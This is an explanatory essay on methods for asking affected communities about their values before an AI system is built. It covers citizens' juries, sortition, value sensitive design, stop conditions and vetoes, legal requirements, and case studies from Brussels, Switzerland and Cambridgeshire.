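# Methods for Eliciting Stakeholder Values Before an AI System Is Deployed

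## What it means to ask about values before an AI system is built

Eliciting stakeholder values means asking the people an AI system would affect what matters to them, whether they want the system at all, and under what conditions they would accept it. Developers can ask before anyone has collected data or written code, when an answer can still change the plan. The methods come from political theory, the design of computer systems, and the mathematics of voting. Researchers generally agree that developers should ask, but they agree much less on what the answers should be able to change.

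A hypothetical case in *Envisioning Communities* (Bondi, Xu and colleagues, 2021) shows why asking about values is harder than it sounds. A team of designers is trying to prevent poaching, but the community where their system would operate finds it acceptable to hunt elephants. The paper describes the case in a single sentence and doesn't specify what the two sides disagree about. But poaching means illegal hunting, so the designers have already taken a side by calling the problem "poaching".

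### Values, preferences, interests and beliefs

Suppose the designers propose cameras that detect hunters, and four residents say no. Intel's TrailGuard AI, which picks out poachers in camera-trap images, is a real example of such a system. One resident thinks the herd is growing and needs no protection. That is a factual belief, which a count of the elephants could disprove. A farmer who loses part of her maize to elephants every year has an interest in the outcome, because it would leave her better or worse off whether or not she mentions it. A shopkeeper would welcome more rangers but not cameras. He has a preference, which is a ranking of particular options or a choice between them. An old hunter says that families there have always lived by hunting and that outsiders have no business ending it. He is stating a value, which is something a person considers important and which gives reasons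 for many particular choices.

These four people would look identical in a yes-or-no survey. Friedman, Kahn and Borning, in *Value Sensitive Design and Information Systems*, define a value as "what a person or group of people consider important in life", which is broad enough to include morning tea as well as clean air. They also warn against conflating values with facts, since no fact by itself entails that anything is good. An elephant count might therefore persuade the resident who thinks the herd is growing without changing the hunter's view.

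People can have the same preference but different values. The farmer and the hunter want the same thing for unrelated reasons, so a fence around the maize might satisfy the farmer but do nothing for the hunter. People who share a value can also want different things, as in Bondi and colleagues' example of a community and a design team who both care about public health but disagree over which measures to put first.

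A stakeholder is anyone who would use, run or be affected by the system. Friedman and colleagues separate direct stakeholders, who interact with a system or its output, from indirect stakeholders, who are affected without interacting with either. Designers often forget the indirect group. For example, designers of computerised medical records often considered insurers, hospitals, doctors and nurses but paid too little attention to patients' privacy. In the elephant case, rangers who watch the camera feed would be direct stakeholders, and the farmer and the hunter would be indirect ones. The indirect category can stretch to cover nearly everybody, so Friedman and colleagues suggest giving priority to people whom the system affects strongly and to large groups whom it affects somewhat. The need for such a rule is growing. *Secondary Stakeholders in AI* (2025) observes that the number of people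 with only a murky, indirect relationship to an AI system grows with the system's scale.

### Where the methods come from

In a deliberative forum, a group learns about a question, hears evidence and discusses it before giving a judgement. Such forums are based on the ideal of deliberative democracy. Peter's *Deliberative democracy* quotes the philosopher Joshua Cohen's influential description of that ideal, in which equal citizens justify the terms of their association to one another through public argument and reasoning. Theorists of deliberation were partly reacting against methods that simply add up what people already want. *The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (Delgado, Madaio and colleagues, 2023) summarises their complaint that polls take no account of how people learn and change their minds. One practical form of deliberation is the citizens' jury, which the political scientist Ned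 Crosby devised in 1971 while writing a dissertation on social ethics. According to the Jefferson Center's *Our history*, he wanted a process that would enhance reason and empathy among citizens.

Panels of affected people are smaller and more selective. Their members live with the situation the system would act on, or work closely with people who do. These methods draw most on value sensitive design, an approach that the information scientist Batya Friedman set out under that name in 1996. Its practitioners alternate between conceptual work (who the stakeholders are, what "privacy" or "trust" means in the case at hand), empirical work with the people concerned, and technical work on how a design helps or hinders those values. Friedman later co-wrote the guide to Diverse Voices, a panel method for bringing people whom policymakers usually overlook into the drafting of technology policy.

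Computational social choice collects individual preferences and combines them by a formal rule. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* traces the parent field from Nicolas de Condorcet and Jean-Charles de Borda in eighteenth-century France, through Charles Dodgson, to Kenneth Arrow, Amartya Sen and Duncan Black in the twentieth century. Computer scientists took it up much later. The method can include far more people than a meeting can, but someone must first choose the options they vote on. Delgado and colleagues note that technical experts often fix these options in advance, which assumes that what participants want is among them. For example, residents asked to rank three camera layouts cannot use the ranking to say that they want no cameras.

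### Letting the disagreement surface early

Bondi and colleagues propose using any of these methods early to learn what a community values and would choose. They expect this to reveal stark differences in priorities, and they count that as a success even when it prevents the project from starting, because the team avoids over-investing in work it would later have to end. If the methods don't resolve the differences, the team may have to end the project. They add that community representatives should also have the power to end it, under terms everyone agrees on when the partnership begins.

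This is a brief proposal. The paper does not try it out on a case like the elephants, and it sets no test for when a method has failed or how long a team should keep trying. The reason it gives here is also prudential: to avoid wasted effort. A well-funded developer might accept the waste and carry on. The moral reason for letting a community's values stop a project appears elsewhere in the paper and comes from the capabilities approach.

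The capability approach, which Sen pioneered and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum developed further, judges how people are faring by what they are actually able to do and be. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Capability Approach* (2011) defines a functioning as something a person has achieved, such as being well nourished or educated, and a capability as the real opportunity to achieve it. A woman with the legal right to vote lacks the capability if the nearest polling station is 200 kilometres away and she cannot get there. A neighbour who has a car but chooses not to vote has the capability without the functioning.

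Sen argued against judging how well people live by their resources or their satisfaction. Two people with equal incomes can have unequal lives, for instance when one of them must spend much of hers on a wheelchair. Satisfaction is also misleading, because people who live in deprivation tend to lower their expectations, and a small improvement then pleases them a great deal.

Bondi and colleagues argue that an AI project can count as being for social good only if it responds to the values of the communities it affects. A team cannot know whether its project meets that test without asking those communities. A project that raises total welfare may still harm a minority, and a simple vote will not necessarily protect them. In Bondi and colleagues' example, a majority favours building a heavily polluting factory by a river, over the objections of the people who live at the site. On the capabilities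 view, each person's capabilities matter as ends in their own right, so the majority's gain does not settle whether the factory should be built. Somebody must then decide which capabilities a project should serve. Nussbaum defends a list of ten for every country, while Sen refuses to fix a list without public reasoning. Bondi and colleagues side with Sen and leave the choice to community consensus.

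Sen's own observation about lowered expectations exposes a weak point in the argument. If hardship can distort what people say satisfies them, it can presumably distort what they tell a consultant they value. Sen responds by referring to the lives people "have reason to value", which introduces a standard of reasonableness beyond mere opinion. But someone has to apply that standard, and a design team that wants its cameras could easily decide that the villagers' refusal is unreasonable. Deliberation helps somewhat, since it requires the designers to give their reasons too.

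The capability approach also offers less support for protecting the elephants. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that capability theories in the Western tradition might struggle to account for the protection of animals. Nussbaum's list does include people's relations with "other species", but a community that draws up its own list may leave that out. Designers who care about elephants for their own sake would then have to argue for protecting them on other grounds.

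### Priorities, conditions and verdicts

A consultation can produce a list of priorities, a set of conditions, or a verdict on whether to build the system at all. The residents might rank crop protection first, a clinic second and elephants much lower. They might require that the cameras store no faces and that the village can switch them off. Teams that set out to get one of these results often report it as though it were another. Residents who rank their needs have not consented to anything. Setting conditions implies a qualified yes, unless nobody can meet them, in which case it amounts to a refusal. A bare verdict settles the matter, but designers can't learn from it what they might have done differently.

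Value sensitive design works best for setting the conditions a system must meet. Friedman and colleagues describe a notification service for people who work together remotely, in which one person's desire for privacy overrides the others' desire to know what she is doing. They advise designers to treat most conflicts between values as constraints on the design rather than as either/or choices. This advice is sensible for a team that should be building something but less useful to one that perhaps should not, because a designer who assumes that an acceptable version exists will keep looking for it. Friedman and colleagues also quote the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum's 1972 complaint that where an ordinary person might ask "Do we need these things?", technologists ask how to make them safe.

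Published research offers almost no examples of how to ask stakeholders whether an AI system should be built at all. Delgado and colleagues examined 80 research articles that reported participatory methods in AI design. In 68 of them, researchers elicited preferences or values through methods such as surveys, interviews and role-play, and 57 of those 68 engaged with stakeholders only once. Stakeholders helped shape the system's scope and purpose in 8 of the 80, and in none could they rule out AI as a solution. The survey may have missed cases where they could, because it covered only articles that describe the design of an AI system, and a project that participants stopped at the outset would seldom lead to such an article.

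### Why a verdict has to come early

Stakeholders' priorities stay useful for a long time, and a team can consult them even when it revises a system that has been running for years. Their conditions get harder to meet as work proceeds, because developers decide much of what matters near the start. *Two Means to an End Goal* (2025) makes this point about public-sector AI, where choices of input features and data types become policy decisions that the public never debates. Delay does the most damage to a verdict on whether to build the system at all. Once an organisation has hired staff, signed contracts and announced a launch date, accepting a "no" from the community means writing all of that off, and the people who receive the answer are usually the ones who would have to explain the loss.

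Sometimes the decision to use an AI system comes before any consultation. *Stakeholder Participation in AI* (Delgado, Yang and colleagues, 2021) reports that public-sector interviewees described legislation mandating AI risk-assessment tools. Stakeholders in such cases could discuss how to deploy the tool but not whether to. The *Human rights, democracy, and the rule of law assurance framework* (2022), a proposal for assessing AI projects, recommends that teams unsure whether an AI system is the right approach evaluate this before taking any further steps, with expert and stakeholder input where appropriate.

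In the more recent *Voices in the Loop*, Mushkani (2026) mapped 131 participatory AI projects and found participation most often at problem formulation, in 85 of them, compared with 16 for model training and 9 for model development. However, people who help formulate a problem are not necessarily free to reject the solution. The map also includes only initiatives that develop, deploy or maintain an AI-enabled system, so, like the 2023 survey, it can capture few projects that ended because people said no.

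*Are We Asking the Right Questions?* (2024), a study of AI in policing, found that community members could identify ethical problems before anyone had built the system. This contradicts developers' usual excuse for not asking early, that lay people lack the technical knowledge to give useful feedback. A better objection is that people have nothing to look at so early. A farmer asked about "an AI system for conservation" can only guess at what she would be accepting. The policing researchers dealt with this by showing people example applications, which led to deeper and more nuanced conversations. A mock-up of that kind commits nobody to anything, but any agreement based on it is provisional, since the finished system may differ. Bondi and colleagues would have the panel and partners meet again at agreed checkpoints, so that residents who had accepted the cameras in principle could reconsider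 after seeing what they record.

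## Setting up the process: who takes part, what is asked and what the answer can change

Every method requires someone to decide who takes part, what to ask them and what their answers can change. In AI projects, the team itself usually decides. Delgado and colleagues found that project leads picked the participants in 74 of the 80 projects they surveyed, and one practitioner described the recruiting as "just talk to some of your friends". A team that picks participants this casually can determine the result by whom it includes.

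### Listing the people affected

The work starts with a list of direct and indirect stakeholders. The GovAI Coalition, a network of mostly US public agencies, gives a procedure for this in its *Community Engagement Handbook for Artificial Intelligence* (March 2026). Agency staff write down who will use the system, who will be affected without using it, who was overlooked in earlier projects that affected them, and which unions represent the workers concerned. They also look up known failures of the technique. Computer vision, for example, has been worse at detecting people in wheelchairs, so wheelchair users go on the list for any system that relies on it. This step finds people who don't yet know that the system concerns them. The agency then prioritizes at least three groups.

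Well-meaning organisations can still consult the wrong people. An agency leader interviewed for *The Situate AI Guidebook* (Kawakami, Coston and colleagues, 2024) recalled that staff used to say the community was informing their work, then realised that these were not necessarily the people their decisions affected. A researcher on one project told Delgado and colleagues that the team had started with whoever was easy to contact and had left out the people the project was supposed to benefit.

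Once the team has the list, it can draw a sample of the general public or go to the people most affected. A sample shows what the district as a whole would accept after some thought, which matters when everyone pays for the system or lives with it. But if the burden falls on a few people, a representative sample will consist mainly of people with little to lose. *Bringing AI Participation Down to Scale* (2024) argues that participants need not be statistically representative and can instead be chosen representatives of communities with a stake in the outcome.

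### Drawing a jury by lottery

Sortition means choosing participants by lottery, usually with quotas so that the group resembles the population. *Fair algorithms for selecting citizens' assemblies* (Flanigan, Gölz and colleagues, 2021) describes the usual two stages. Organisers invite thousands of people at random, and those who are willing form a pool. A computer then draws the panel at random from the pool, within the quotas. For a panel of 40, organisers might require between 19 and 21 women. Quotas are used because some groups, such as college graduates, accept invitations more often than others.

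Quotas make selection less equal, because people from groups that seldom volunteer must get a higher chance of selection than the rest. Older software made the chances more unequal than necessary. In one real lottery, 312 volunteers competed for 35 seats, an average chance of 11.2%, but the older algorithm gave at least one of them a chance of no more than 0.32%. Flanigan and colleagues' replacement, which raises the lowest chance as far as the quotas allow, increased that minimum to 6.7%.

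No algorithm can do much for a very small group. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the district in the elephant case has 10,000 adults, 6,000 in town and 4,000 in the countryside, and that 300 of the country people live by hunting. The organisers want a jury of 25. They stratify by residence, which means dividing the population into groups and filling a fixed number of seats from each, in this case 15 from the town and 10 from the countryside. The hunters are 3% of the adults, so their proportional share is 0.75 of a seat.

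Hunters make up 7.5% of rural residents. If the organisers fill the ten rural seats at random, the chance that no hunter gets one is 0.925 to the power of 10, or about 46%. If they filled all 25 seats without stratification, it would be 0.97 to the power of 25, or about 47%, so dividing the seats by residence barely helps. If hunters accept the invitation half as often as their neighbours, rather than equally often as assumed here, the chance of a jury without a hunter rises to about two in three.

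Kalaycı and Micha (2026), in *Temporal Panel Selection in Ongoing Citizens' Assemblies*, use a proportionality rule that entitles a group to a seat on a panel of *k* people once it makes up 1/*k* of the population. For a jury of 25 the threshold is 4%, so the hunters, at 3%, are not guaranteed a seat. Kalaycı and Micha's remedy is to apply the rule across successive panels, which suits permanent assemblies whose members rotate. Four juries of 25 have 100 seats between them, and the hunters would be entitled to three. But they may still have no seat on the first jury, which is a problem if that jury decides about the cameras.

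Adding more quotas soon becomes impossible, because six traits with three values each already give 729 combinations, far more than any panel has seats. De Azevedo and Gölz (2026), in *Maximally Random Sortition*, instead give every panel that satisfies the quotas an equal chance of being picked. When they left out one category of quotas, such as age, their panels were more likely than those of earlier algorithms to satisfy it anyway. But a group without its own quota can still be underrepresented by chance.

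The organisers therefore have to oversample, for instance by reserving three of the ten country seats for hunters. With only one seat, a single hunter would have to speak for all 300 among 24 other jurors, and might drop out. *Alternates, Assemble!* (2025) compares dropout across 25 assemblies in the United States and Canada and finds that some groups lose more members than others, which is why some organisers add seats for groups they expect to have more dropouts.

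Three hunters now hold 12% of the seats, four times their share of the population. This does no harm in a discussion, where the point is for the others to hear them, but it distorts a vote. The organisers can correct for it by counting each hunter's vote as a quarter and each of the other seven country votes as about 1.3, which gives the hunters 0.75 votes out of 25. The hunters will then lose any vote on which the rest of the district broadly agrees. Oversampling gives a small minority more seats, but if its objection should be able to stop the project, it needs a power that doesn't depend on its numbers.

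### Asking whether to build, and compared with what

Suppose the team asks its jury, "How should the camera system work?" Jurors will reply with conditions, such as deleting the footage after a month, and even those who would rather have no cameras will seem to have accepted the system. The team could instead ask whether the district should have cameras at all, given the alternatives of more rangers, fences around the maize, payment for lost crops, or no change. Naming the alternatives matters as much as asking "whether", because people who hear of only one remedy for a real problem may accept a poor one.

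Current practice shifts between the two. In its outreach template, the GovAI Coalition tells agencies to seek input on "whether and how to use this system". In its sample script for a 90-minute session, staff present the technology for five to seven minutes, then residents spend ten minutes on first reactions and fifteen minutes each on hopes, concerns and expectations. The expectations are about how the city will use the data, who can see it and how long the city will keep it. The facilitator never asks whether the city should go ahead. A resident can say no while discussing concerns, but the note-taker will probably record the objection as a concern.

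The Coalition also offers arguments for persuading reluctant managers, including that early engagement reduces public resistance and streamlines implementation. These arguments may well work, but a manager who agrees to a consultation for those reasons expects the system to be implemented afterwards.

Even so, residents can change what a city builds without having a formal say in whether it gets built. San José was testing AI object detection for street safety when residents and advocacy groups raised privacy objections. The city stopped testing the detection of homeless encampments and graffiti and concentrated on potholes and rubbish. The pilot continued, but without the part that mattered to people living in the encampments. This example comes from the Coalition's own showcase, so it is presumably one of the better ones.

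The presentation can push people towards a yes as much as the question can. *Bringing AI Participation Down to Scale* cites studies of carbon removal in which researchers left out sleek promotional images and limited expert jargon so that the technology would not seem inevitable. For the same reason, a team that shows villagers a mock-up of the camera feed could also show them a drawing of the fence. *Reconfiguring Participatory Design to Resist AI Realism* (2024) argues more broadly that participation limited to design input takes AI as given and leaves claims about its benefits unchecked. It mentions cases in which communities decided whether to use AI, but treats them as rare exceptions.

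### The Situate AI Guidebook

Kawakami and colleagues built their guidebook around the decision whether to develop or deploy a proposed tool at all, having seen the consequences when agencies skip it. Michigan's unemployment agency, for example, used a fraud-detection system called MiDAS for over two years before realising that it had falsely flagged more than 90% of its cases.

Between November 2022 and June 2023 the researchers worked with seven agency leaders, seven developers and analysts, seven frontline workers and eleven community advocates, mostly from four US public agencies and three advocacy groups. Each session began with a choice of scenario, such as deciding whether to pursue a particular algorithm. Participants then listed the questions an agency should discuss in that scenario. They started from a blank board and saw other people's questions only afterwards, so that earlier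 answers would not steer them. Between sessions the researchers merged and reworded the lists, and participants in later sessions checked the result for gaps and unclear wording. This produced 132 questions in four groups.

| Group | Questions | An example, paraphrased |
|---|---|---|
| Goals and intended use | 52 | What evidence is there that the problem exists, and that technology could remedy it? |
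| Societal and legal considerations | 38 | Can the people affected take legal action? |
| Data and modelling constraints | 18 | Has the definition of the data changed over time? |
| Organisational governance | 24 | Who will actually monitor the tool, and how far is that from the ideal team? |

Another question on goals is what problems the tool would cause elsewhere if it worked perfectly. In one case, for example, leadership wanted a model to find fraud where nobody yet suspected any, but a developer realised that it would send investigators more cases than they could handle.

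In the researchers' proposed process, a facilitator chooses the topics and participants, then notes disagreements as the group works through a selection of the questions. The facilitator then writes a report with a recommendation, the main reasons for it, any follow-up tasks needed to support it, and the strongest counter-arguments with a response to each. The agency publishes the report and invites comment. An earlier version required everyone to agree on the recommendation before the project could move forward. The researchers dropped this rule after participants objected that colleagues with different values and goals would never agree. Dropping it was probably wise, because a group that must agree tends to settle on wording that offends nobody, and listing the counter-arguments keeps a record of the dissent.

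The guidebook's main limitation is that it is for agency staff. Community advocates helped write the questions, but under the proposed process residents can usually comment only after staff have drafted a recommendation. The report template also has no place for staff to state what finding would reverse the recommendation. Kawakami and colleagues had not yet tested whether using the guidebook improves agencies' decisions, though the agencies they worked with planned to explore it in pilots.

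### Advice, a duty to reply or a veto

Participants can answer carefully without knowing what effect their answers will have. If the answers are advice, the organisation may ignore them. If the organisation has a duty to reply, it must say publicly what it heard, what it will do about it and why it rejects the rest. If a named group has a veto, that group can stop the project. Many public bodies use a finer scale from the International Association for Public Participation, whose five levels are inform, consult, involve, collaborate and empower. Only the last level gives the public the final decision. The GovAI Coalition has agencies choose a level in advance.

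A duty to reply takes little effort to meet and addresses a common grievance. An advocate told Kawakami and colleagues that agencies invite the community in, announce that they have engaged it, and never follow up. The GovAI Coalition's timetable has agencies report back within about a month and explain their next steps in the month or so after that. But an organisation can meet this duty with a well-written refusal.

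A veto needs more drafting because someone has to write down who holds it, which decisions it covers and when it expires. A public agency may also lack the authority to hand over its decisions. In the Coalition's worked example, senior leaders or the city council must approve the transfer. A veto can also be unfair. If the 300 hunters, who are 3% of the district, had one, they could overrule everyone who wants the elephants alive.

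A stop condition is a finding, agreed in advance, that would end the project. It binds the organisation without giving one group the whole decision. In the elephant case it might read: "If most of the hunters' panel still reject every camera design after two rounds of changes, we will not build the system." To be useful, it should also state who judges whether it has been met, by what date, and what happens if it has, for instance that the funder releases no more money. Deciding which findings should end the project is a separate and harder question.

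The team should write these conditions down before it consults anyone, because people who want a project can explain away almost any result. In an interview for *Going public* (Groves, Peppin and colleagues, 2023), a practitioner at a large technology company recalled an instruction to "go back and get a different answer" from participants. A written stop condition might not have prevented that instruction, but the practitioner could have pointed out that it clearly broke an agreement.

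*Power to the People?* (2022) lists questions for testing participatory processes. One is whether people can refuse to take part, or withdraw, without harm to themselves or their communities. Another is whether participants can still influence decisions from earlier phases. If they can't, and the decision to build was made before they were consulted, a stop condition can't halt the project.

### How much power participants usually get

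A post on the OECD's AI policy site, *Stakeholder involvement should follow an AI system's entire lifecycle*, cites a review of 80 participatory AI initiatives, most of which consulted people on narrow details and gave them no real power to decide. The number and finding match the survey by Delgado and colleagues, whom *Reconfiguring Participatory Design to Resist AI Realism* credits with a review of 80 projects. These are almost certainly the same study, so repeated citations of the figure count as one piece of evidence.

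All 80 projects in the survey let participants shape the user interface. Only 8 let them comment on the model itself, such as what it should optimise or which features it should use, and only 3 kept community members involved from beginning to end. No team reported discussing participants' role with them early on, or agreeing with them on what their answers could change.

Groves and colleagues found much the same in commercial AI labs. They interviewed twelve people, nine of them lab practitioners, between September 2022 and January 2023, and concluded that participation there gave the public no decision-making power and had little lasting effect on the labs. The method interviewees named most often was consultation with outside experts. The sample is small, and the interviews predate most of the labs' current products. But the researchers sought people interested in participation, who would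 probably have known of better examples if their companies had any.

Mushkani's map is more encouraging, as he classes 39 of its 131 projects as community-led and only 6 as public consultation. But he included only projects with a documented way for stakeholders to influence decisions, so the map leaves out most token exercises. It shows that participation with some influence exists in many places, but not how common it is.

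Organisers have replies to all this, mostly about money and time. Practitioners told Delgado and colleagues that people at the top of the organisation set targets that leave little room for participants' wishes. One admitted to sometimes using "participatory" to mean two hours, and argued that this was better than nothing. Groves and colleagues heard that many lab staff have no background in social science and lack the skills for long-term work with communities. Their interviewees also found it hard to consult anyone about a general-purpose model, because its uses, and so the people it will affect, are unclear. According to the OECD post, travel, translation and compensation for community governance in Malawi cost more than a typical AI development budget allows.

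These costs explain short sessions and small panels better than they explain participants' lack of power. The GovAI Coalition's template offers participants $100 each for a session and their community organisation $300, so a session with eight people costs at most $1,100 in payments, plus staff time. Promising those eight people a reasoned reply would add a few days' work, and a veto would add more, since people need longer to decide than to react. But the largest potential loss from a veto is the project itself, a loss that has little to do with workshop budgets. One of Delgado and colleagues' interviewees hinted at this, admitting to being "a little jaded" about companies' willingness to change course.

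Two hours of consultation may not be better than none, because they can do harm if the organisation later cites them as the community's consent, a risk that the OECD post describes. An organisation that can manage only two hours should at least tell participants that it is asking for advice rather than consent.

### What the law requires

If organisations seldom give up power voluntarily, the law could require them to. *The urban right to AI* (2026) argues that people affected by urban AI should have enforceable standing instead of optional engagement. Existing law falls well short of this.

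The European Union's nearest equivalent is the fundamental rights impact assessment in the AI Act, which concerns high-risk systems. Most of the Act's high-risk duties do not apply yet. The European Parliament adopted amendments, the Digital Omnibus on AI, in June 2026, and Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, judges that the EU mainly gained time. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve*, gives the new deadline for most systems in Annex III, the Act's list of high-risk uses, as 2 December 2027. The Act takes full effect only in 2028, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026. An impact assessment is no substitute for a consultation, because officials can complete an assessment without consulting anyone unless the rules require it.

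In the United States, federal rules on high-impact AI apply only to federal agencies, not to the state, county and city agencies that run many of the services discussed here, including child welfare. Kawakami and colleagues noted in 2024 that the country did not require public agencies even to document their early discussions about AI. A city that wants its residents' answer to affect its decisions will generally have to write that commitment itself.

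## Citizens' juries, assemblies and other deliberative forums

Ned Crosby devised the citizens' jury, which usually takes several days and ends with recommendations that its members have agreed on. A citizens' assembly works the same way but is usually larger. Pop Stefanija and Heyman (2026), in *Deliberating the algorithmic future*, cite an OECD database of 733 such processes up to 2023, on subjects ranging from climate policy to water tariffs. They know of only a few on AI, and hardly any on a specific system that developers were still designing.

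### From recruitment to report

A jury starts with a charge, the question it has to answer. The organisation that wants the answer usually agrees the charge with an outside firm. The firm recruits the jurors, hires the facilitators and runs the sessions, so that people with a stake in the project don't lead the discussion. Pop Stefanija and Heyman write that a jury meets for six to eight hours a day over at least three to five days. One of the usual criteria they list for holding a jury is that the question has no easy yes-or-no answer. That criterion suits climate policy, but it could lead organisers to think that "should we build this?" is the wrong kind of question for a jury.

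In the EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026), organisers from EPFL, a federal university of technology in Lausanne, and the University of Geneva describe each step of one assembly. They wrote to 7,000 random addresses in French-speaking Switzerland, and 734 people filled in a questionnaire. Of those, 177 were free on all four days, and a weighted lottery picked 40. Demoscan, an association that specialises in such events, designed and ran the sessions over two weekends in November 2025.

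On the first day the citizens agreed on discussion rules, such as equal speaking time and confidentiality. They then heard an introduction to AI from a professor and talked with two members of parliament. On the second day they questioned more experts, and small groups wrote down the issues they thought mattered. A preference vote left eight clusters of issues. On the third day the groups debated which to keep and merged some, leaving five, and a separate group then wrote objectives for each. On the last day the citizens drafted proposals, debated them in front of everyone and voted where they had to choose. An editor changed the wording live on a large screen. Unlike some forums now, the assembly did not use AI to draft the group's statement. Its 20 proposals include a federal office for AI, a label for work made by humans, and a levy on providers whose AI causes lasting job losses.

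A jury can also publish a minority statement, in which members who disagree give their reasons in their own words. The Swiss report gives the final wording of each proposal but no vote counts, so a reader can't tell whether one passed by 39 votes to 1 or by 21 to 19. The reasons matter even more to a developer than the vote count. If the three hunters on the elephant jury lose by 22 votes to 3, the team needs to know whether they object to where the cameras are placed or to outsiders policing the hunt at all.

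Deliberative polls involve more people and skip the drafting. The political scientist James Fishkin, who directs Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, developed the method. Participants fill in a questionnaire, read a briefing, talk in small groups, question a panel of experts and then fill in the same questionnaire again. A control group only fills in the questionnaires, which helps researchers separate the effect of the discussion from that of news over the same period. The Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* describes a poll it ran on Colorado's AI law in October 2025, with 254 participants and 340 controls.

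Juries take a lot of time and money. The Swiss assembly took 160 days of citizens' time, not counting staff time. Organisers also have to pay for recruitment, a venue, facilitators and usually the jurors. Stanford saves on facilitators by holding its discussions on a video platform that manages the speaking queue, prompts quiet people to speak and moves the group through the agenda. Having language models play the citizens would be cheaper still, but this has not worked so far. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) tested 498 AI agents built from the survey records of participants in a real South Korean poll. The agents failed to reproduce either the participants' initial opinions or the way those opinions changed.

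### The Brussels jury on sharing out electricity

Pop Stefanija and Heyman's jury considered a hypothetical AI system. Their research project assumed that Brussels might one day face brownouts, when there is too little electricity for everyone, and that software would then decide which households got power and how much. No one had collected data for such a system, built a model or planned to deploy it. The researchers wanted to know what principles residents would set for it and what they would forbid it to do.

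Recruiters found 100 volunteers through online and street campaigns, and the organisers drew a stratified sample of 20. Only 14 came to the first eight-hour session, 12 to the second and 9 to the third, although the sessions were at weekends and the jurors were paid. Several jurors said they had joined because they were already interested in AI or civic affairs. A jury drawn from keen volunteers no longer represents a city once it loses more than half its planned members, although it can still have a good discussion.

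Jurors spent about a third of the time learning. A computer scientist and a legal scholar gave evidence, and jurors took home a folder of material in plain language. The discussions followed guidance ethics, an approach in which participants first learn about a technology, then map the people, values and effects involved, and finally choose ways to protect those values. Guidance ethics is about how to bring an innovation into society, so it leaves no room for asking whether to do so.

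In one exercise, the facilitators gave jurors two fictional types of household and asked which should get electricity first. The descriptions were short and the pairing was random, but the discussion soon became emotional. Jurors appealed to solidarity, vulnerability and equity, and saw that a system forced to make a binary choice would leave out most of what they had discussed. Pop Stefanija and Heyman drew from this the implicit conclusion that some dilemmas may be too complex for AI to resolve.

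At the third session the jurors wrote stories of up to 15 lines, set in a future where the system was running. The stories could be utopian or dystopian, and had to include a time, a place, characters and events. DALL-E, an AI image generator, then illustrated them. Writing a story makes a juror imagine a particular person losing power on a particular evening, which is hard to do from a description of an allocation algorithm. Pop Stefanija and Heyman credit the stories and pictures with bringing out values that the jurors had not yet put into words. There was no comparison jury without them, so it is unclear how much they added. The exercise also could not make up for missing facts. Jurors kept asking what data the system would use and how it would decide, and the researchers had no definite answers.

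The jury agreed on seven principles, each tied to a value:

| Value | What the system must do |
|---|---|
| Fairness | Guarantee everyone's primary needs |
| Solidarity | Redistribute in favour of disadvantaged people |
| Safety | Cut nobody off without first checking their situation |
| Impartiality | Exclude certain discriminatory data |
| Privacy | Collect and process as little data as it can while still working |
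| Transparency | Give access to its algorithms, in ordinary language, so that people can audit them |
| Justice | Take users' objections into account |

Pop Stefanija and Heyman admit that the list looks much like the abstract principles that experts produce without consulting anyone. But it is more demanding if a developer takes it literally. To favour disadvantaged households, the system needs data on who is ill or poor, and the privacy principle limits how much it may collect. Checking every household's situation before a power cut could take too long to protect the grid. In a severe shortage, nobody could guarantee everyone's primary needs. Since these conditions may be impossible to meet, some jurors may have been closer to rejecting the system than the list suggests.

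Early in the planning, the researchers told the facilitators to discourage jurors from asking whether AI should be used at all. They thought the question was legitimate, but they were working within a collaborative project about AI. As a result, they can't report how many jurors would have preferred to have no system. One juror complained in the questionnaire afterwards that there had been "no debate about if AI is necessary". The format was still useful in other ways, because people without technical training spent three days discussing a system before anyone had built it, and talked about it in terms of their own lives.

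### Whether participants could say no

The three other recent forums below left participants more room to reject a system than the Brussels jury did, but none asked them a plain yes-or-no question about one.

| Forum | Participants | Could they refuse? | Did anyone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brussels jury | 14, 12 and 9 at successive sessions | No | One juror objected that the question was missing |
| Swiss assembly | 40 for four days | It had no particular system to refuse | Citizens asked for limits on AI and for the right not to use it |
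| UK dialogue on local government | 95 online, then 29 and 26 at two workshops | They could name red lines and criticise projects | Some ruled out whole services or suggested remedies without AI |
| Stanford forum on AI agents | 503 from the US and India | They could object to particular uses | They were wary of medical and financial tasks |

The Swiss citizens chose their own issues, so they could have called for a ban on some kind of AI. Their proposals are mostly about education, funding, labelling and regulation. In the preamble they went further, asking that people remain free not to use AI and that AI systems have less power to decide things on their own. Nobody showed them a particular product, so treating their views as approval or rejection of one would be wrong.

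The UK dialogue gave residents some influence over which systems to build. ai@cam, the University of Cambridge's AI programme, commissioned it, and the research agency Hopkins Van Mil ran it from November 2025 to May 2026. In the first phase, 95 Cambridgeshire residents worked through online exercises for five days, and 29 of them met for a workshop. ai@cam used the findings to set its criteria for funding AI projects in local councils, then chose six projects. In the second phase, 26 residents questioned the people building those projects.

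The organisers asked residents about red lines from the start. According to ai@cam's *Public dialogue on AI in local government*, residents named few hard ones, although many thought that AI should never make final decisions. Some ruled out AI in entire services, including housing and social services, but most would have allowed it in any service under the right conditions. Three of the six projects that ai@cam went on to fund concern social housing, which is compatible with the majority's view but goes against the residents who had ruled out AI in housing.

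Residents also questioned individual projects, as Hopkins Van Mil recorded in ai@cam's *AI in Local Government* (2026). One project would analyse footage from bin lorries to find illegally dumped rubbish. Several people suggested that the crews could report it themselves, and one suggested cutting the fee of about £40 for collecting bulky waste. Another project would help tenants bid for social housing, and a participant asked why an ordinary filtered search on a website wouldn't do. A third would predict which council homes need repairs. A tenant replied that the council already knew about the terrible windows in their home and had done nothing.

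These are reasons not to build something. The report lists the last two under "Concerns and questions", and a note-taker following the GovAI Coalition's script would probably put them there too. Residents asked whether local government should use AI for particular projects. ai@cam's *The next phase of the AI conversation* (2026) says people no longer ask whether local government should use AI, which may be true of AI in general. Residents also wanted the researchers to admit when a project fails and to be willing to stop it, although the dialogue did not settle what would count as failure.

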